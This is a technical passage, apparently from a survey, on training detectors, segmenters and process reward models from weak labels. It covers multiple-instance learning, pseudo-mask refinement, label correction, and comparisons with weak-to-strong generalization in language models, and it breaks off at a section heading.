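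- Train a second classifier on these labels as if they were ground truth.
- Use the second classifier's top box to label boxes for a third, and the third's to label boxes for a fourth.

All four classifiers share one network and train at the same time. The early labels are poor, so Tang and colleagues multiply each box's loss by the score of the top box that labeled it, and that score is low at the start of training. This weighting raised the mAP of a mid-sized network from 32.8 to 37.9. The same network scored 29.5 without refinement and 35.6 with one extra classifier.

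The overlap rule is supposed to spread the label from a part to the whole object, but this works only if the part is large enough. The tight box around the duck in the 16-patch photo covers six patches. If the top box covers four of them, its IoU with the tight box is 4/6, and the tight box gets the label "duck". If the top box covers only two, the IoU is 2/6, and OICR trains the next classifier to label the correct box as background.

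The scores by category fit this account. With VGG16, OICR scored higher than WSDDN on bicycles (62.4 against 50.1) and buses, but much lower on cats (28.4 against 42.6) and dogs (25.3 against 38.2). Tang and colleagues explain that animals and people change shape a lot while their heads look much the same, so the detector keeps finding heads. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refinement, because OICR's base network lacked some of WSDDN's extra components, including its overlap term.

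Like the heat-map method for making pseudo-masks, OICR turns correct tags into full-format labels that contain errors. Tang and colleagues then trained a standard detector, Fast R-CNN, on the top boxes from two combined OICR networks. The combined networks scored 42.0 and the detector scored 47.0, so here too a student did better than the model that labeled its data.

| Detector | Labels for the VOC photos | mAP, VOC 2007 |
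| --- | --- | --- |
| WSDDN, VGG16 | Tags | 34.8 |
| OICR, VGG16 | Tags | 41.2 |
| OICR combined, then Fast R-CNN | Tags | 47.0 |
| DANCE (2025) | Tags | 58.5 |
| DANCE with boxes proposed by SAM | Tags | 63.5 |
| Standard detector, ResNet-50 | Boxes | 77.2 |

Guo, He and colleagues (2025) introduced DANCE in *Dual-Thresholded Heatmap-Guided Proposal Clustering and Negative Certainty Supervision with Enhanced Base Network*. They note that nearly all methods in the field still use WSDDN with refinement stages in the style of OICR. DANCE uses heat maps to choose which boxes become labels. A high threshold separates neighbouring objects but misses their edges, while a low threshold covers whole objects but merges neighbours. For each object, DANCE takes the best-scoring box that lies between the two outlines.

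DANCE also uses the fact that negative labels are certain. In a photo tagged only "person" and "horse", no box can contain a cat. Many earlier methods ignored boxes that overlap too little with any chosen box, but DANCE trains on these too, lowering their scores for every category missing from the photo's tags.

DANCE scores 52.9 on "person", against 9.4 for WSDDN. Part of the gain comes from the heat maps, which are produced by a network that learned from SAM, so the "tags" label in the table omits the billion masks used to train SAM. The fully supervised score, from *P2Object* (2025), comes from a newer network than DANCE's VGG16, so the remaining gap of 14 to 19 points isn't entirely due to the labels.

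### When bags are only noisy labels

In 1998, Blum and Kalai proved that learning from bags is easy if the instances in a bag are independent draws from a single distribution. As Sabato and Tishby state the result, any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from instances with one-sided random label noise can also be learned efficiently from bags.

The reduction is short. Draw one instance at random from each bag and give it the bag's label. A positive instance always gets the right label, because its presence makes the bag positive. A negative instance gets the wrong label if at least one of the other n − 1 instances is positive. If each instance is positive with probability p, this happens with probability

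1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For p = 0.05 and n = 10 this is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 0.37. So positive instances are labeled "positive" 100% of the time and negative instances 37% of the time. The noise affects only negative instances, and at the same rate for each, so a learner with enough examples can separate the two groups with any cut-off between 0.37 and 1.

Larger bags make this slower. With n = 100, a negative instance is labeled "positive" 99.4% of the time. A single negative label proves that a kind of instance is negative, but one appears only about once in 160 examples, compared with once in 1.6 examples for bags of ten.

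Photos don't meet the independence condition, because a photo with one patch of water usually has many, and ducks tend to appear in photos with water. Suppose a collection has 500 lake photos, 400 of them with ducks, and 500 street photos, 5 of them with ducks. A random patch of water gets the label "duck" 80% of the time, and a random patch of road 1% of the time. The average error rate for these two kinds of negative patch is about 40%, close to the 37% in the independent case. A learner that assumed a uniform error rate of 40% might set its cut-off at 0.70, halfway between 0.40 and 1, and would then classify water as duck.

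The noise has become a systematic error because similar patches have the same wrong label, so more photos of the same kind won't remove it. If every lake photo had a duck, the result would be the tie described in the argument about ill-posed localization.

Sabato and Tishby drop the independence condition and allow any distribution over bags. They prove that the number of bags a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. Cutting each photo into 256 patches instead of 16 therefore only roughly doubles the bag-size factor in their bound. They also show how to build an efficient learner for bags from any efficient learner that handles one-sided errors.

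This doesn't solve the problem with the water patches, because the result is about classifying bags, not the instances in them. In an example from Sabato and Tishby, every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, so every bag is positive. A learner could classify all of those bags correctly, but no number of them would let it tell which instance is which. WSDDN's two scores for "person" show how large the gap between the two tasks can be in practice.

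### Whole answers and their steps

In the usual weak-to-strong experiment, the small model labels each question, chess puzzle or photo separately, and the large model has to predict the same kind of label for the same kind of item, so every bag has one instance. All the pooling rules in the table return that instance's score unchanged, and the noise formula gives 1 − (1 − p)⁰ = 0. The labels still contain errors, but these come from the small model, so multiple-instance learning adds nothing.

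Multiple-instance learning is useful when a model must learn to score the steps of an answer from a judgment of the whole answer. A process reward model scores the steps in a chain of reasoning, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. Labeling each step by hand takes a lot of work, while checking the final answer against a known one takes little. This use of multiple-instance learning predates reasoning models. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) applied it to learning rewards from labels on whole sequences.

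The simplest approach, used as a baseline in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), copies the verdict onto the entire solution. In vision, this would mean labeling every patch with the photo's tag. Math-Shepherd instead has a model finish the solution several times from each step and scores the step by whether those attempts reach the right answer. A wrong step can still get a good score if the model often recovers from it.

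Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, treat the problem as multiple-instance learning, where "positive" here means containing an error. The whole answer is the bag, and its beginnings are the instances (step 1, steps 1 to 2, steps 1 to 3, and so on). They use beginnings instead of single steps because it is unclear what it means for a step to be correct when it builds on a mistake. An answer is wrong if and only if at least one of its beginnings contains an error, which is the standard multiple-instance assumption.

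But max pooling failed badly. The full answer is itself one of the instances and always has the bag's label, so the model can predict every bag's label correctly by scoring only the full answer. In their tests, the model quickly learned to do this and gave every earlier beginning the same meaningless score. It relied on the most informative instance and neglected the others, as image classifiers do when they detect a duck by its head and ignore the rest of its body.

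Their remedy is a weighted average in which the weights depend on the scores themselves:

pooled score = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

A small α makes this behave like the max, and a large α makes it behave like the mean. For example, a wrong answer might have four steps with the error in step 3, and a collapsed model might score its four beginnings 0, 0, 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the weights are about 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.71. Each beginning that scored 0 gets a push of about 0.14, so its score starts to rise. With α = 0.1, the push is below 0.0001, and the model stays collapsed.

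Steps 1 and 2, which are correct, get the same upward push as step 3, which is wrong. The scores separate because correct opening steps also appear in correct answers, which push their scores back down. Jia and colleagues prove that if, for some fixed M, no set of negative instances appears in positive bags more than M times as often as in negative bags, then the true labels are the unique best solution when α is small enough.

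Jia and colleagues call this assumption mild, but it has the same problem as the water example. In the collection of lakes and streets, water appears in 400 photos with ducks and 100 without, a ratio of 4. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, a correct opening step shared by all the attempts appears in 99 failures and one success, a ratio of 99. If the model never solves the problem, the ratio has no limit. Correct steps are therefore most likely to look wrong in the hardest problems. They report that the method beat earlier ones trained on final answers at finding errors and at choosing among several answers.

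Noisy-or pooling also fits this problem. Let rₜ be the model's probability that step t is correct, given that the earlier steps are. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the probability that the first error is at step j as (1 − rⱼ) times the product of the earlier r's. Summing over all the steps gives 1 − Π rₜ, the noisy-or of the error probabilities. If a three-step answer has r = 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of an error somewhere is 0.68. Given the verdict "wrong", the probability that the first error is at step 1 is 15%, at step 2 13% and at step 3 72%. The model can still take the shortcut, though, because it can match every verdict by placing every first error at the last step.

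Gadetsky and colleagues then drop the verdicts altogether. They measure how likely a language model is to write a plus or a minus after each step, judging several solutions together, and train a step scorer on the result. The scorer's accuracy at locating first errors was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of the same language model judging each solution alone. This is closer to training on a weak labeler's output than to multiple-instance learning, because a model now supplies a label for every step.

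Two other papers combine verdicts and step labels differently. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on a mix of solutions with step labels and solutions with only a final verdict. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes its reasoning about a solution, then a label for each step, then a verdict, and training rewards only the verdict. The paper argues that this favors careful checking of steps when a correct verdict depends on it. If the model can reach the verdict another way, such as by solving the problem itself, the reward does not encourage accurate step labels.

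All the methods that use verdicts are vulnerable to lucky answers, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right number. Gadetsky and colleagues warn that training on final answers can reinforce such reasoning. Under the standard assumption, every step of a solution with a correct answer is correct, so one lucky solution with ten steps can supply several false labels that the method treats as certain.

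A weak labeler would make this worse. The verdicts in these experiments come from known answers, so they lack detail but are mostly right. If a person who can't follow the algebra approves a ten-step proof with an error in step 4, the method learns that steps 4 to 10 are sound. If the same person rejects a valid proof, training raises the error scores of correct steps.

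## Making and refining pseudo-masks

Multiple-instance learning gives a score to every patch of a tagged photo, but a segmentation model needs a category for every pixel it trains on. Most methods that learn segmentation from tags close that gap with pseudo-masks, in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the tags and compute a class activation map for each category in a photo's tag. Researchers call the regions with the highest scores the seed.
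2. Apply thresholds. High scores become the category, low scores become background, and pixels in between get the label "ignore", which removes them from the loss.
3. Refine the mask with something the tag doesn't contain, such as the colours in the photo.
4. Train a segmentation model (a segmenter) on the refined pseudo-masks.
5. Use the segmenter to label the training photos again, and train a new one on its labels.

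The first three steps change the format of a label. They involve no teacher, because no mask exists yet for a student to copy. The problem looks like weak-to-strong generalization only at step 4, which step 5 repeats.

### Seeds and ignored pixels

Here is an invented heat map for the duck photo, with each score divided by the highest, next to the labels produced by two thresholds. Scores above 0.4 are labeled duck (D), scores below 0.15 are labeled water (a dot), and the rest are labeled "ignore" (a question mark).

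```
heat map                seed
0.0  0.1  0.0  0.0      .  .  .  .
0.1  1.0  0.6  0.2      .  D  D  ?
0.0  0.5  0.3  0.2      .  D  ?  ?
0.0  0.3  0.1  0.0      .  ?  .  .
```

The 0.3 in the bottom row is the duck's reflection, and the 0.2 at the end of the second row is a clump of reeds. The reflection scores higher than the tail (the 0.2 at the end of the third row), so no single threshold can recover the duck. The best single threshold keeps seven patches and has an IoU of 5/7, or 0.71. With two thresholds, all 12 labeled patches are correct, but the seed covers only three of the duck's five patches, so the segmenter has to learn about tails from other photos.

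A classifier trained on tags has no "background" category, so the pipeline has to compute a background score separately. *Pseudo-mask Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula (1 − s)^α, where s is the patch's highest score for any category. If that score is 0.3, for duck, the background score is 0.7 when α is 1, and the patch counts as background. When α is 4, the background score falls to 0.24 and the patch counts as duck. So α acts as a threshold, and the tags don't determine it. Li and colleagues searched values from 0 to 20 and report results on the validation images, which have human masks, so this step uses a little ground truth.

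They also flatten the heat map by raising every score to a power below 1. The power depends on how uneven the scores are, and for the duck photo it is 0.76. This raises the tail from 0.20 to 0.29, but also the reflection from 0.30 to 0.40. Flattening keeps the scores in the same order, so it helps when an object scores too low overall, but not when some of the background scores higher than part of the object.

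In photos with several categories, heat maps can overlap. The classifier scores each category separately, so a 0.6 for "horse" and a 0.5 for "person" can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues divide each score by the total for that category in the photo and give the pixel to the category with the larger share. If the horse's scores add up to 300 and the person's to 100, the shares are 0.002 and 0.005, and the pixel goes to the person. The rule favours small objects, which is right for a rider on a horse but wrong for a person standing behind one.

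### Following colour edges

A conditional random field (CRF) is a statistical model that chooses the labels of all the pixels in an image together. The usual version, dense CRF, assigns a cost to every possible mask and searches for a mask with a low cost:

cost = Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ k(i, j), where the second sum runs over pairs of pixels with different labels

k(i, j) = w₁ · exp(−d²/2a² − c²/2b²) + w₂ · exp(−d²/2g²)

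Here xᵢ is the label of pixel i, and uᵢ(xᵢ) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the heat map gives to that label. The distance between two pixels is d, and their difference in colour is c. The constants w₁ and w₂ set the strength of the two terms in k, and a, b and g set how quickly the terms fall off. The first term penalises giving different labels to nearby pixels of similar colour. The second removes small isolated specks.

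Suppose the heat map gives the duck's tail a probability of 0.3 for duck and 0.7 for water. The penalty for each label is the negative log of its probability, which is 1.20 for duck and 0.36 for water, so the tail taken alone would be labelled water. But the patch next to it is part of the duck's body and has the same brown colour, so separating the two adds a penalty of, say, 1.5. Separating the tail from the reeds above it or the water below it adds 0.1 each. The total penalty is then 0.36 + 1.5 = 1.86 for water and 1.20 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.40 for duck, so the tail is labelled duck.

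The CRF uses the photo's full-resolution colours, which neither the tag nor the heat map contains. Li and colleagues' heat map has one score for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so even a perfect heat map would have jagged outlines. Like the colour term in box-supervised training, the CRF fails where an object and its background have the same colour.

### Spreading labels by affinity

An affinity measures how likely two nearby pixels are to belong to the same category. A CRF computes its links between pixels from a fixed formula, while AffinityNet, which Jiwoon Ahn and Suha Kwak introduced in 2018, trains a network to predict affinities.

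The training examples come from the seeds. Two nearby pixels are treated as similar if they have the same confident label and as dissimilar if their confident labels differ. Pairs that include a pixel without a confident label are not used. To find the confident areas, the method runs a CRF twice, once with a high background score and once with a low one. In a photo of a duck on water, pixels still labeled duck with the high score are probably duck, and pixels still labeled water with the low score are probably water.

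A random walk then spreads the scores. At each step, a patch's new score is the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores, weighted by affinity. Suppose the affinities for the duck photo are perfect, with 1 between neighbours on the same side of the duck's outline and 0 across it. After one step, the five duck patches score 0.70, 0.63, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25. The reflection falls from 0.30 to 0.13 because its only remaining links are to water. No background patch scores above 0.13, so a threshold of 0.2 now gives the true mask. With more steps, the duck patches would settle at 0.53 and the water at 0.07.

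Real affinities have errors. If the network links the body to the reflection even slightly, the duck's score spreads into the lake, and with enough steps all 16 patches would have the same score. So the walk has to stop after a limited number of steps.

The random walk uses no new labels, but it adds a pattern learned from many photos. If the confident areas of some photos include a tail next to a body, the network can learn that the two belong together and apply this where the seed covers only part of the animal. If every tail falls in an ignored area, the network can rely only on its pretrained features to tell which patches look alike. IRNet (2019) similarly uses relations between pixels to learn object outlines, and it also separates neighbouring objects of the same category.

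The evidence for refining with a random walk is mixed. Seven of the eleven earlier methods in Li and colleagues' comparison use one, but when Li and colleagues added one to their own heat map, its score fell from 58.2% to 52.2%. Adding one to their finished pseudo-masks lowered the score by half a point. The random walk may have hurt because their heat maps already covered more of each object, so further spreading mostly reached the background.

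### Outlines from the Segment Anything Model

SAM divides a photo into regions with precise outlines but doesn't name them. According to Zhang and Zhang, the usual way to combine SAM with tags is to give each region the category of the pseudo-mask that overlaps it most. A threshold of 0.25 on the duck's heat map gives a mask with four duck patches and the reflection. If SAM divides the photo into duck and lake, this mask covers 4/5 of the duck and 1/11 of the lake, so the rule labels both regions correctly.

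The result depends on which regions SAM returns. If it outlines the tail separately, the mask doesn't overlap that region, so the tail is labeled as water. If it outlines the reflection separately and the mask covers most of it, the whole reflection is labeled as duck, including any part the mask had correctly left out. Zhang and Zhang warn that this kind of post-processing may amplify errors, and that SAM often splits objects such as bicycles into their parts.

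Ravanbakhsh, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Multi-modal Foundation Models*, give the example of a heat map for "train" that also covers the rails. SAM outlines the rails precisely, and the overlap rule then labels them "train". Their method replaces the heat map with boxes. CLIP predicts which categories a photo contains, Grounding DINO (a detector that finds objects from a text description) draws a box around each, and SAM outlines the object inside the box. When several masks fit, the researchers prefer the one that fills more of the box, which favours whole objects over parts. Rails inside the train's box can still cause errors.

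SAM learned what outlines look like from its huge set of training masks, so it adds much more information than a CRF can get from one photo. Using it also changes the kind of problem. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' pipeline, nobody even tags the training photos. Three pretrained models together produce a full-format mask with errors in it, so whether the pipeline is a weak or a strong labeler depends on the student.

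### Scores at each stage

The 2021 method of Li and colleagues is a useful example because they measured every stage on the same 1,449 PASCAL VOC validation images, although its scores are now old.

| Stage | mIoU |
| --- | --- |
| Heat map | 58.2% |
| After the CRF | 59.2% |
| With flattened scores | 60.8% |
| Finished pseudo-mask | 61.5% |
| Segmenter, ordinary loss | 64.9% |
| Segmenter, capped loss | 66.7% |
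| Relabeled and retrained once | 68.5% |
| Relabeled and retrained twice | 68.3% |

With an ordinary loss, the segmenter scored 3.4 points higher than the method that labeled its training data, and after one round of relabeling it scored 7.0 points higher. The comparison is probably a little unfair to the segmenter, since heat maps normally cover only the categories an image is tagged with, while the segmenter has to find the categories itself. But Li and colleagues also applied a CRF to the segmenter's output, so some of its gain may come from following edges again.

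The ordinary segmenter's PGR is roughly 0.18 and the relabeled one's is roughly 0.38, assuming the same network would reach 80% if trained on human masks. DeepLabV2 scored about that in Colamonaco and colleagues' tests.

The capped loss limits the influence of pixels on which the segmenter strongly disagrees with the label. The cap of 0.5 applies when the segmenter gives the labeled category a probability below 61%, and only once the image's average loss has fallen below 0.5. When those pixels were dropped instead, the segmenter scored 65.4%. As printed, the cap replaces the loss with a constant, which would have the same effect on training as dropping the pixel, so the code presumably scales down the pixel's influence instead. The cap doesn't help with all pseudo-masks. With those from SEAM, a 2020 method that Li and colleagues built on, it lowered the segmenter's score from 64.4% to 63.3%.

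Relabeling isn't reliable either. On Microsoft COCO, one round lowered the score from 36.7% to 35.7%, and Li and colleagues decided when to stop using validation scores, which someone with only tags could not compute. *Improving the Generalization of Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying problem, which is that a model that trains on its own labels accumulates their errors, and its performance drops after many iterations. Its method adapts SAM to new kinds of images by self-training and limits this drift with a loss that penalizes masks too different from those of a frozen copy of the original SAM.

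Papers often score pseudo-masks on the training images and segmenters on the validation images, which can make a segmenter look worse than the masks it was trained on. *Context Patch Fusion With Class Token Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Fu, Li and Wu, 2026) trains a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on tags by averaging each category's four highest patch scores. Its pseudo-masks scored 67.1% on PASCAL VOC before the CRF and 70.8% after it. A DeepLabV2 segmenter trained on these masks scored 69.5% on the validation images, so it seems to have done worse than its labels. But the text doesn't specify the split for the pseudo-masks, and if it was the training images, the two scores aren't comparable.

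On the COCO validation images, Fu and colleagues report scores of 41.3% for the pseudo-masks and 45.4% for the segmenter, a gain of 4.1 points. It is unclear whether the 41.3% includes the CRF, which added 3.7 points on VOC.

Fu and colleagues describe their 69.5% on VOC as state of the art, but the best version of Li and colleagues' method, which used a newer segmentation network, had already reached 70.0% on the same validation images in 2021. Li and colleagues list AffinityNet's final segmenter at 61.7% and IRNet's at 63.5%. The 69.5% is better read as a typical score for a pipeline that uses tags and no foundation model than as the limit of the field.

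### Correcting labels before the network memorizes them

What happens to mislabeled pixels during training helps explain why a segmenter can be more accurate than its pseudo-masks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Early-Learning Correction for Segmentation from Noisy Annotations*, studied this on chest scans from the SegTHOR dataset, in which the model has to outline the heart, aorta, trachea and esophagus. They randomly grew or shrank the true outlines until the masks had an mIoU of about 0.6 with the originals. Then they trained a network on the damaged masks and compared its output on the mislabeled pixels with both the true and the wrong labels.

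The overlap with the true labels rose at first and later fell, while the overlap with the wrong labels rose substantially throughout training. The network thus fits the correctly labeled pixels first and memorizes the errors later. The same thing happened with pseudo-masks on PASCAL VOC, where a network trained on masks that missed a dog's body outlined the body at first but later left it out. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in students that overfit to their teachers.

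Liu and colleagues' method, ADELE, replaces labels with the network's own predictions between the two phases. Finding the right moment is difficult because nobody has the truth for the training images. They use the overlap between the network's output and the given labels, errors included, which rises quickly during early learning and slowly during memorization. They fit a curve to it,

f(t) = a(1 − exp(−b·tᶜ)),

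where t is training time, and start correcting when the curve's slope has fallen by 90% from its value at t = 1.

For example, with c = 1 the slope is proportional to exp(−b·t), so it has fallen by 90% from its value at t = 1 when t = 1 + 2.3/b. A category with b = 0.5 reaches that point during the sixth epoch (pass through the training data), and one with b = 0.2 during the thirteenth. ADELE therefore chooses when to start correcting labels separately for each category. From then on, it corrects that category's labels repeatedly, but only at pixels where the network's confidence is above a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8.

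Correcting each category at its own time turned out to be essential. On the SegTHOR test images, ADELE scored 71.1%, the same network without correction scored 62.6%, and correcting all categories at the same time gave 40.7%.

ADELE also trains on each image at three sizes and penalizes the network when its predictions for them disagree. The table shows how much each part contributes, measured by mIoU on validation images at the end of training. The VOC labels are SEAM's pseudo-masks.

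| Training | SegTHOR, labels fixed | SegTHOR, labels corrected | VOC, labels fixed | VOC, labels corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One image size | 58.8 | 65.2 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| Three sizes | 60.7 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Three sizes, with penalty | 62.5 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 69.3 |

The method's main result on VOC is a gain of 4.8 points, from 64.5% to 69.3%, but 2.2 of those points appear without any label correction. Correction adds 1.1 to 2.6 points on VOC and 6.4 to 9.7 on SegTHOR, where the errors were random. With AffinityNet's pseudo-masks, the full method raised the VOC score from 61.7% to 64.8%.

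Results varied widely by category. "Boat" rose from 40.4% to 67.1%, which accounts for about 1.3 points of the average gain. "Chair" fell from 29.1% to 26.6% and "potted plant" from 48.9% to 43.8%, while "bicycle" stayed at 33%. Liu and colleagues show training masks that fill in the whole bicycle, gaps included, and masks that consistently label a chair as a sofa. Because these errors are systematic, the most common pattern in the labels is itself wrong. The network learns that pattern first, so there is no early phase in which it is right.

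### The same steps in weak-to-strong work

Several of these steps have close relatives in research on language models.

| Step in segmentation | Closest weak-to-strong method |
| --- | --- |
| Making a seed from a tag | None |
| Following colour edges | None |
| Spreading labels by affinity | Averaging labels over similar questions, a loose match |
| Ignoring uncertain pixels | Dropping weak labels that are probably wrong |
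| Correcting labels during training | Using the student's own label where it probably knows the answer |
| Relabeling and retraining | Having the strong model rewrite the weak labels |

In weak-to-strong generalization, the closest match to ignoring pixels is filtering weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal activations at the last word of the answer. It then trained the student only on the answers with the highest predicted reliability. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter student and a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher scored 52.6% on multiple-choice questions and 6.9% on chess puzzles.

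| Training labels | Multiple choice | Chess puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.4% | 0% |
| Random weak labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Same number of true labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which uses the untrained student as its baseline, while PGR uses the teacher. On the multiple-choice questions, training on random weak labels gives a recovery of 87% but a PGR of 0.97, and the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78. Recovery is the stricter measure here because it excludes what the student could do before training.

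In chess, a student trained on filtered weak labels beat one trained on true labels, because the filter also changes which puzzles the student trains on. The teacher rarely solves a puzzle, but about 95% of the moves the filter kept were correct, since it could choose from a large pool and favoured easier puzzles. When the researchers kept those puzzles but substituted the correct moves, the student scored 43.6%, about the same as with the teacher's moves, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. Puzzles of matching difficulty chosen without the filter gave only 35.9%, so the benefit isn't explained by the filtered puzzles being easier.

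The filter itself needs some ground-truth labels for training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used labeled questions from other benchmarks in the same format, or other puzzles from the same chess collection, and the filter worked less well when the format changed. It made little difference on competition mathematics, where it had learned from easier problems. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 26.6% with trusted labels, 26.0% with random weak labels and 27.4% with true labels.

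Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace weak labels on questions they think the student can probably answer correctly. They use other datasets with known answers to train a classifier on the strong model to predict whether that model can answer a given question. If the predicted probability exceeds 0.8, the student trains on its own label; otherwise, it trains on the weak one. This is closer to ADELE's correction than to ignoring labels, since both methods substitute the student's confident predictions. The confidence loss also does this, but it applies the same weight to every example.

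With a teacher of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, the method raised the PGR from 0.45 with plain fine-tuning to 0.71 on science questions, from 0.18 to 0.41 on reading comprehension, and from 0.21 to 0.45 on commonsense questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher, the PGR on reading comprehension reached only 0.15.

Lang and colleagues also adjust the remaining weak labels using those of similar questions:

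new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of the other questions, weighted by similarity

This has the same form as one step of a random walk, with affinities that come from the student's internal representation of each question. It changes labels much less, because it can move a label by at most 0.1. A weak label of 0.4 becomes 0.45 when the labels of similar questions average 0.9. Even so, removing this step lowered the PGR by 0.03 to 0.07.

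In weak-to-strong generalization, the counterpart of relabeling is to have the strong model rewrite the weak model's labels. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) put some of the weak model's answers into the strong model's prompt as examples and ask it to answer the remaining questions. They then fine-tune the strong model on its new answers. In one experiment, the weak model had to answer as a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given other pirate answers as examples, kept the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman.

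They analyze this with a model in which the strong model is a mixture of possible behaviours, and the weak model shows the right behaviour with errors. Up to a constant, the student's error is at most

d·σ²/n + Σ (αₖ/α*) · exp(−m·ρ)

where d is the number of input dimensions, σ² the noise in the answers, n the number of rewritten answers and m the number of examples in the prompt. The sum runs over the wrong behaviours, αₖ is the weight of each in the mixture, and α* is the weight of the right one. The constant ρ is larger when the weak model is better. With ten equally likely behaviours and ρ = 0.1, the second term is 3.3 for 10 examples and 0.06 for 50. The result depends on the assumption that the strong model already has the wanted behaviour and only needs to recognize it.

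In tests of the pirate persona with GPT-4o-mini as the student and Llama 2 as the teacher, rewriting scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style. Bootstrapping scored 3.8 for content and 8.4 for style, so the student learned the style along with the errors. A stand-in for the confidence loss, which trained on both models' answers, scored 7.9 for content and 2.4 for style. Plain fine-tuning on weak answers often made GPT-3.5 worse at mathematics. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization should count as a success only if the student does better than it did before fine-tuning. Segmentation has no such baseline, because a segmenter that starts from an image classifier can't produce masks before it trains on some.

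Somerstep and colleagues rewrite the labels once, before the strong model trains on any weak answers, whereas a segmenter trains on faulty masks and then relabels the same photos. In this respect their method is closer to refinement with SAM, where a strong pretrained model also improves rough labels without first training on them.

Repeated relabeling is the subject of Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. Their procedure has four steps per round:

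- Split the weak supervisor's answers into two halves and fine-tune a strong model on each.
- Have each model answer the questions in the half it didn't train on.
- Ask the weak supervisor to compare each new answer with the old one, and replace the old answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset.
- Train a new model from scratch on the updated answers.

The split avoids a problem with Li and colleagues' relabeling. A model that labels its own training examples tends to repeat the errors it memorized from them. On mathematics, coding and safe instruction-following, the procedure beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the model itself on the same kind of comparison. DPO either overfitted to the supervisor's mistakes or, with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, changed too little to correct earlier errors. Zhang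 and colleagues' frozen copy of SAM involves the same trade-off between overfitting and changing too little.

Ye and colleagues write that the answers improve as long as the supervisor picks the better one more than half the time. Improvement also depends on how good the new answers are. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the new answer is the correct one in 30% of the pairs where exactly one answer is correct. Out of every 100 such pairs, the supervisor then accepts 18 improvements and 28 errors. With this supervisor, the answers improve only if the new answer is the correct one in more than 40% of those pairs.

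Replacing answers without asking the supervisor made the final model worse, possibly because models degrade when they train on their own unfiltered output. Li and colleagues' relabeling has no comparable check, although image tags could provide a limited one. If the segmenter marks a cat in a photo tagged only "duck", that part of the new mask is wrong.

Making a seed has no counterpart in weak-to-strong experiments because they start with labels in the full format. The CRF has none either, because it relies on images having neighbouring pixels and objects that usually have visible edges. Lang and colleagues' averaging comes closest to the CRF, but it links questions using the student's own representation, whereas a colour edge is in the photo regardless of what the student has learned. If the student confuses two kinds of question, the averaging will mix their labels.

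## When a student can correct the errors in its labels

ADELE's label correction gained more on randomly damaged masks than on pseudo-masks that repeated the same mistakes. Random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose an annotator labels similar patches of open water and presses the wrong key 30% of the time. A student that learns the most common label will be wrong about 8% of the time after 11 patches and less than 0.01% of the time after 101.

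If a weak model consistently mistakes reflections for ducks, it labels all 101 of 101 reflections "duck", and more photos only make the error look like a rule. The one-sided noise calculation for bags also relied on errors averaging out, and it failed for lake photos because similar patches had the same wrong label.

### Errors that are a fixed function of the input

Lang and colleagues, whose 2024 theorem supplied the 32% limit in the nuclei study, argue that the usual theory of noisy labels doesn't apply to a model's mistakes. A trained teacher model normally gives the same photo x the same label ỹ(x) every time, so the chance that ỹ(x) differs from the correct label y(x) is either 0 or 1. The usual theories assume that labels are corrupted at random. In class-conditional noise, for example, every duck has the same chance of being labeled "goose". Lang and colleagues doubt that even instance-dependent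 noise, in which the chance of an error varies with the input, fits a model's mistakes.

An error rate of 1 on some inputs is, by definition, an extreme case of instance-dependent noise. If the label for an input is wrong every time, no amount of data alone can fix it, so any guarantee that the student will correct the error has to use some fact about the student or about how the inputs relate to each other.

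Lang and colleagues show how weak a guarantee can be without such a fact. An earlier bound for students trained on rule-based labels limits the student's error on the labeled inputs to 4α(1 − α), where α is the share of wrong labels, and counts every unlabeled input as an error. With 20% wrong labels, the limit on the labeled inputs is 64%, higher than the 50% error of random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

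They name two effects that such bounds miss. In pseudolabel correction, the student makes fewer errors than its training labels contain. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on inputs the teacher left unlabeled. For example, a segmenter might learn to outline tails even though the seeds left most tails as "ignore".

### The correction theorem

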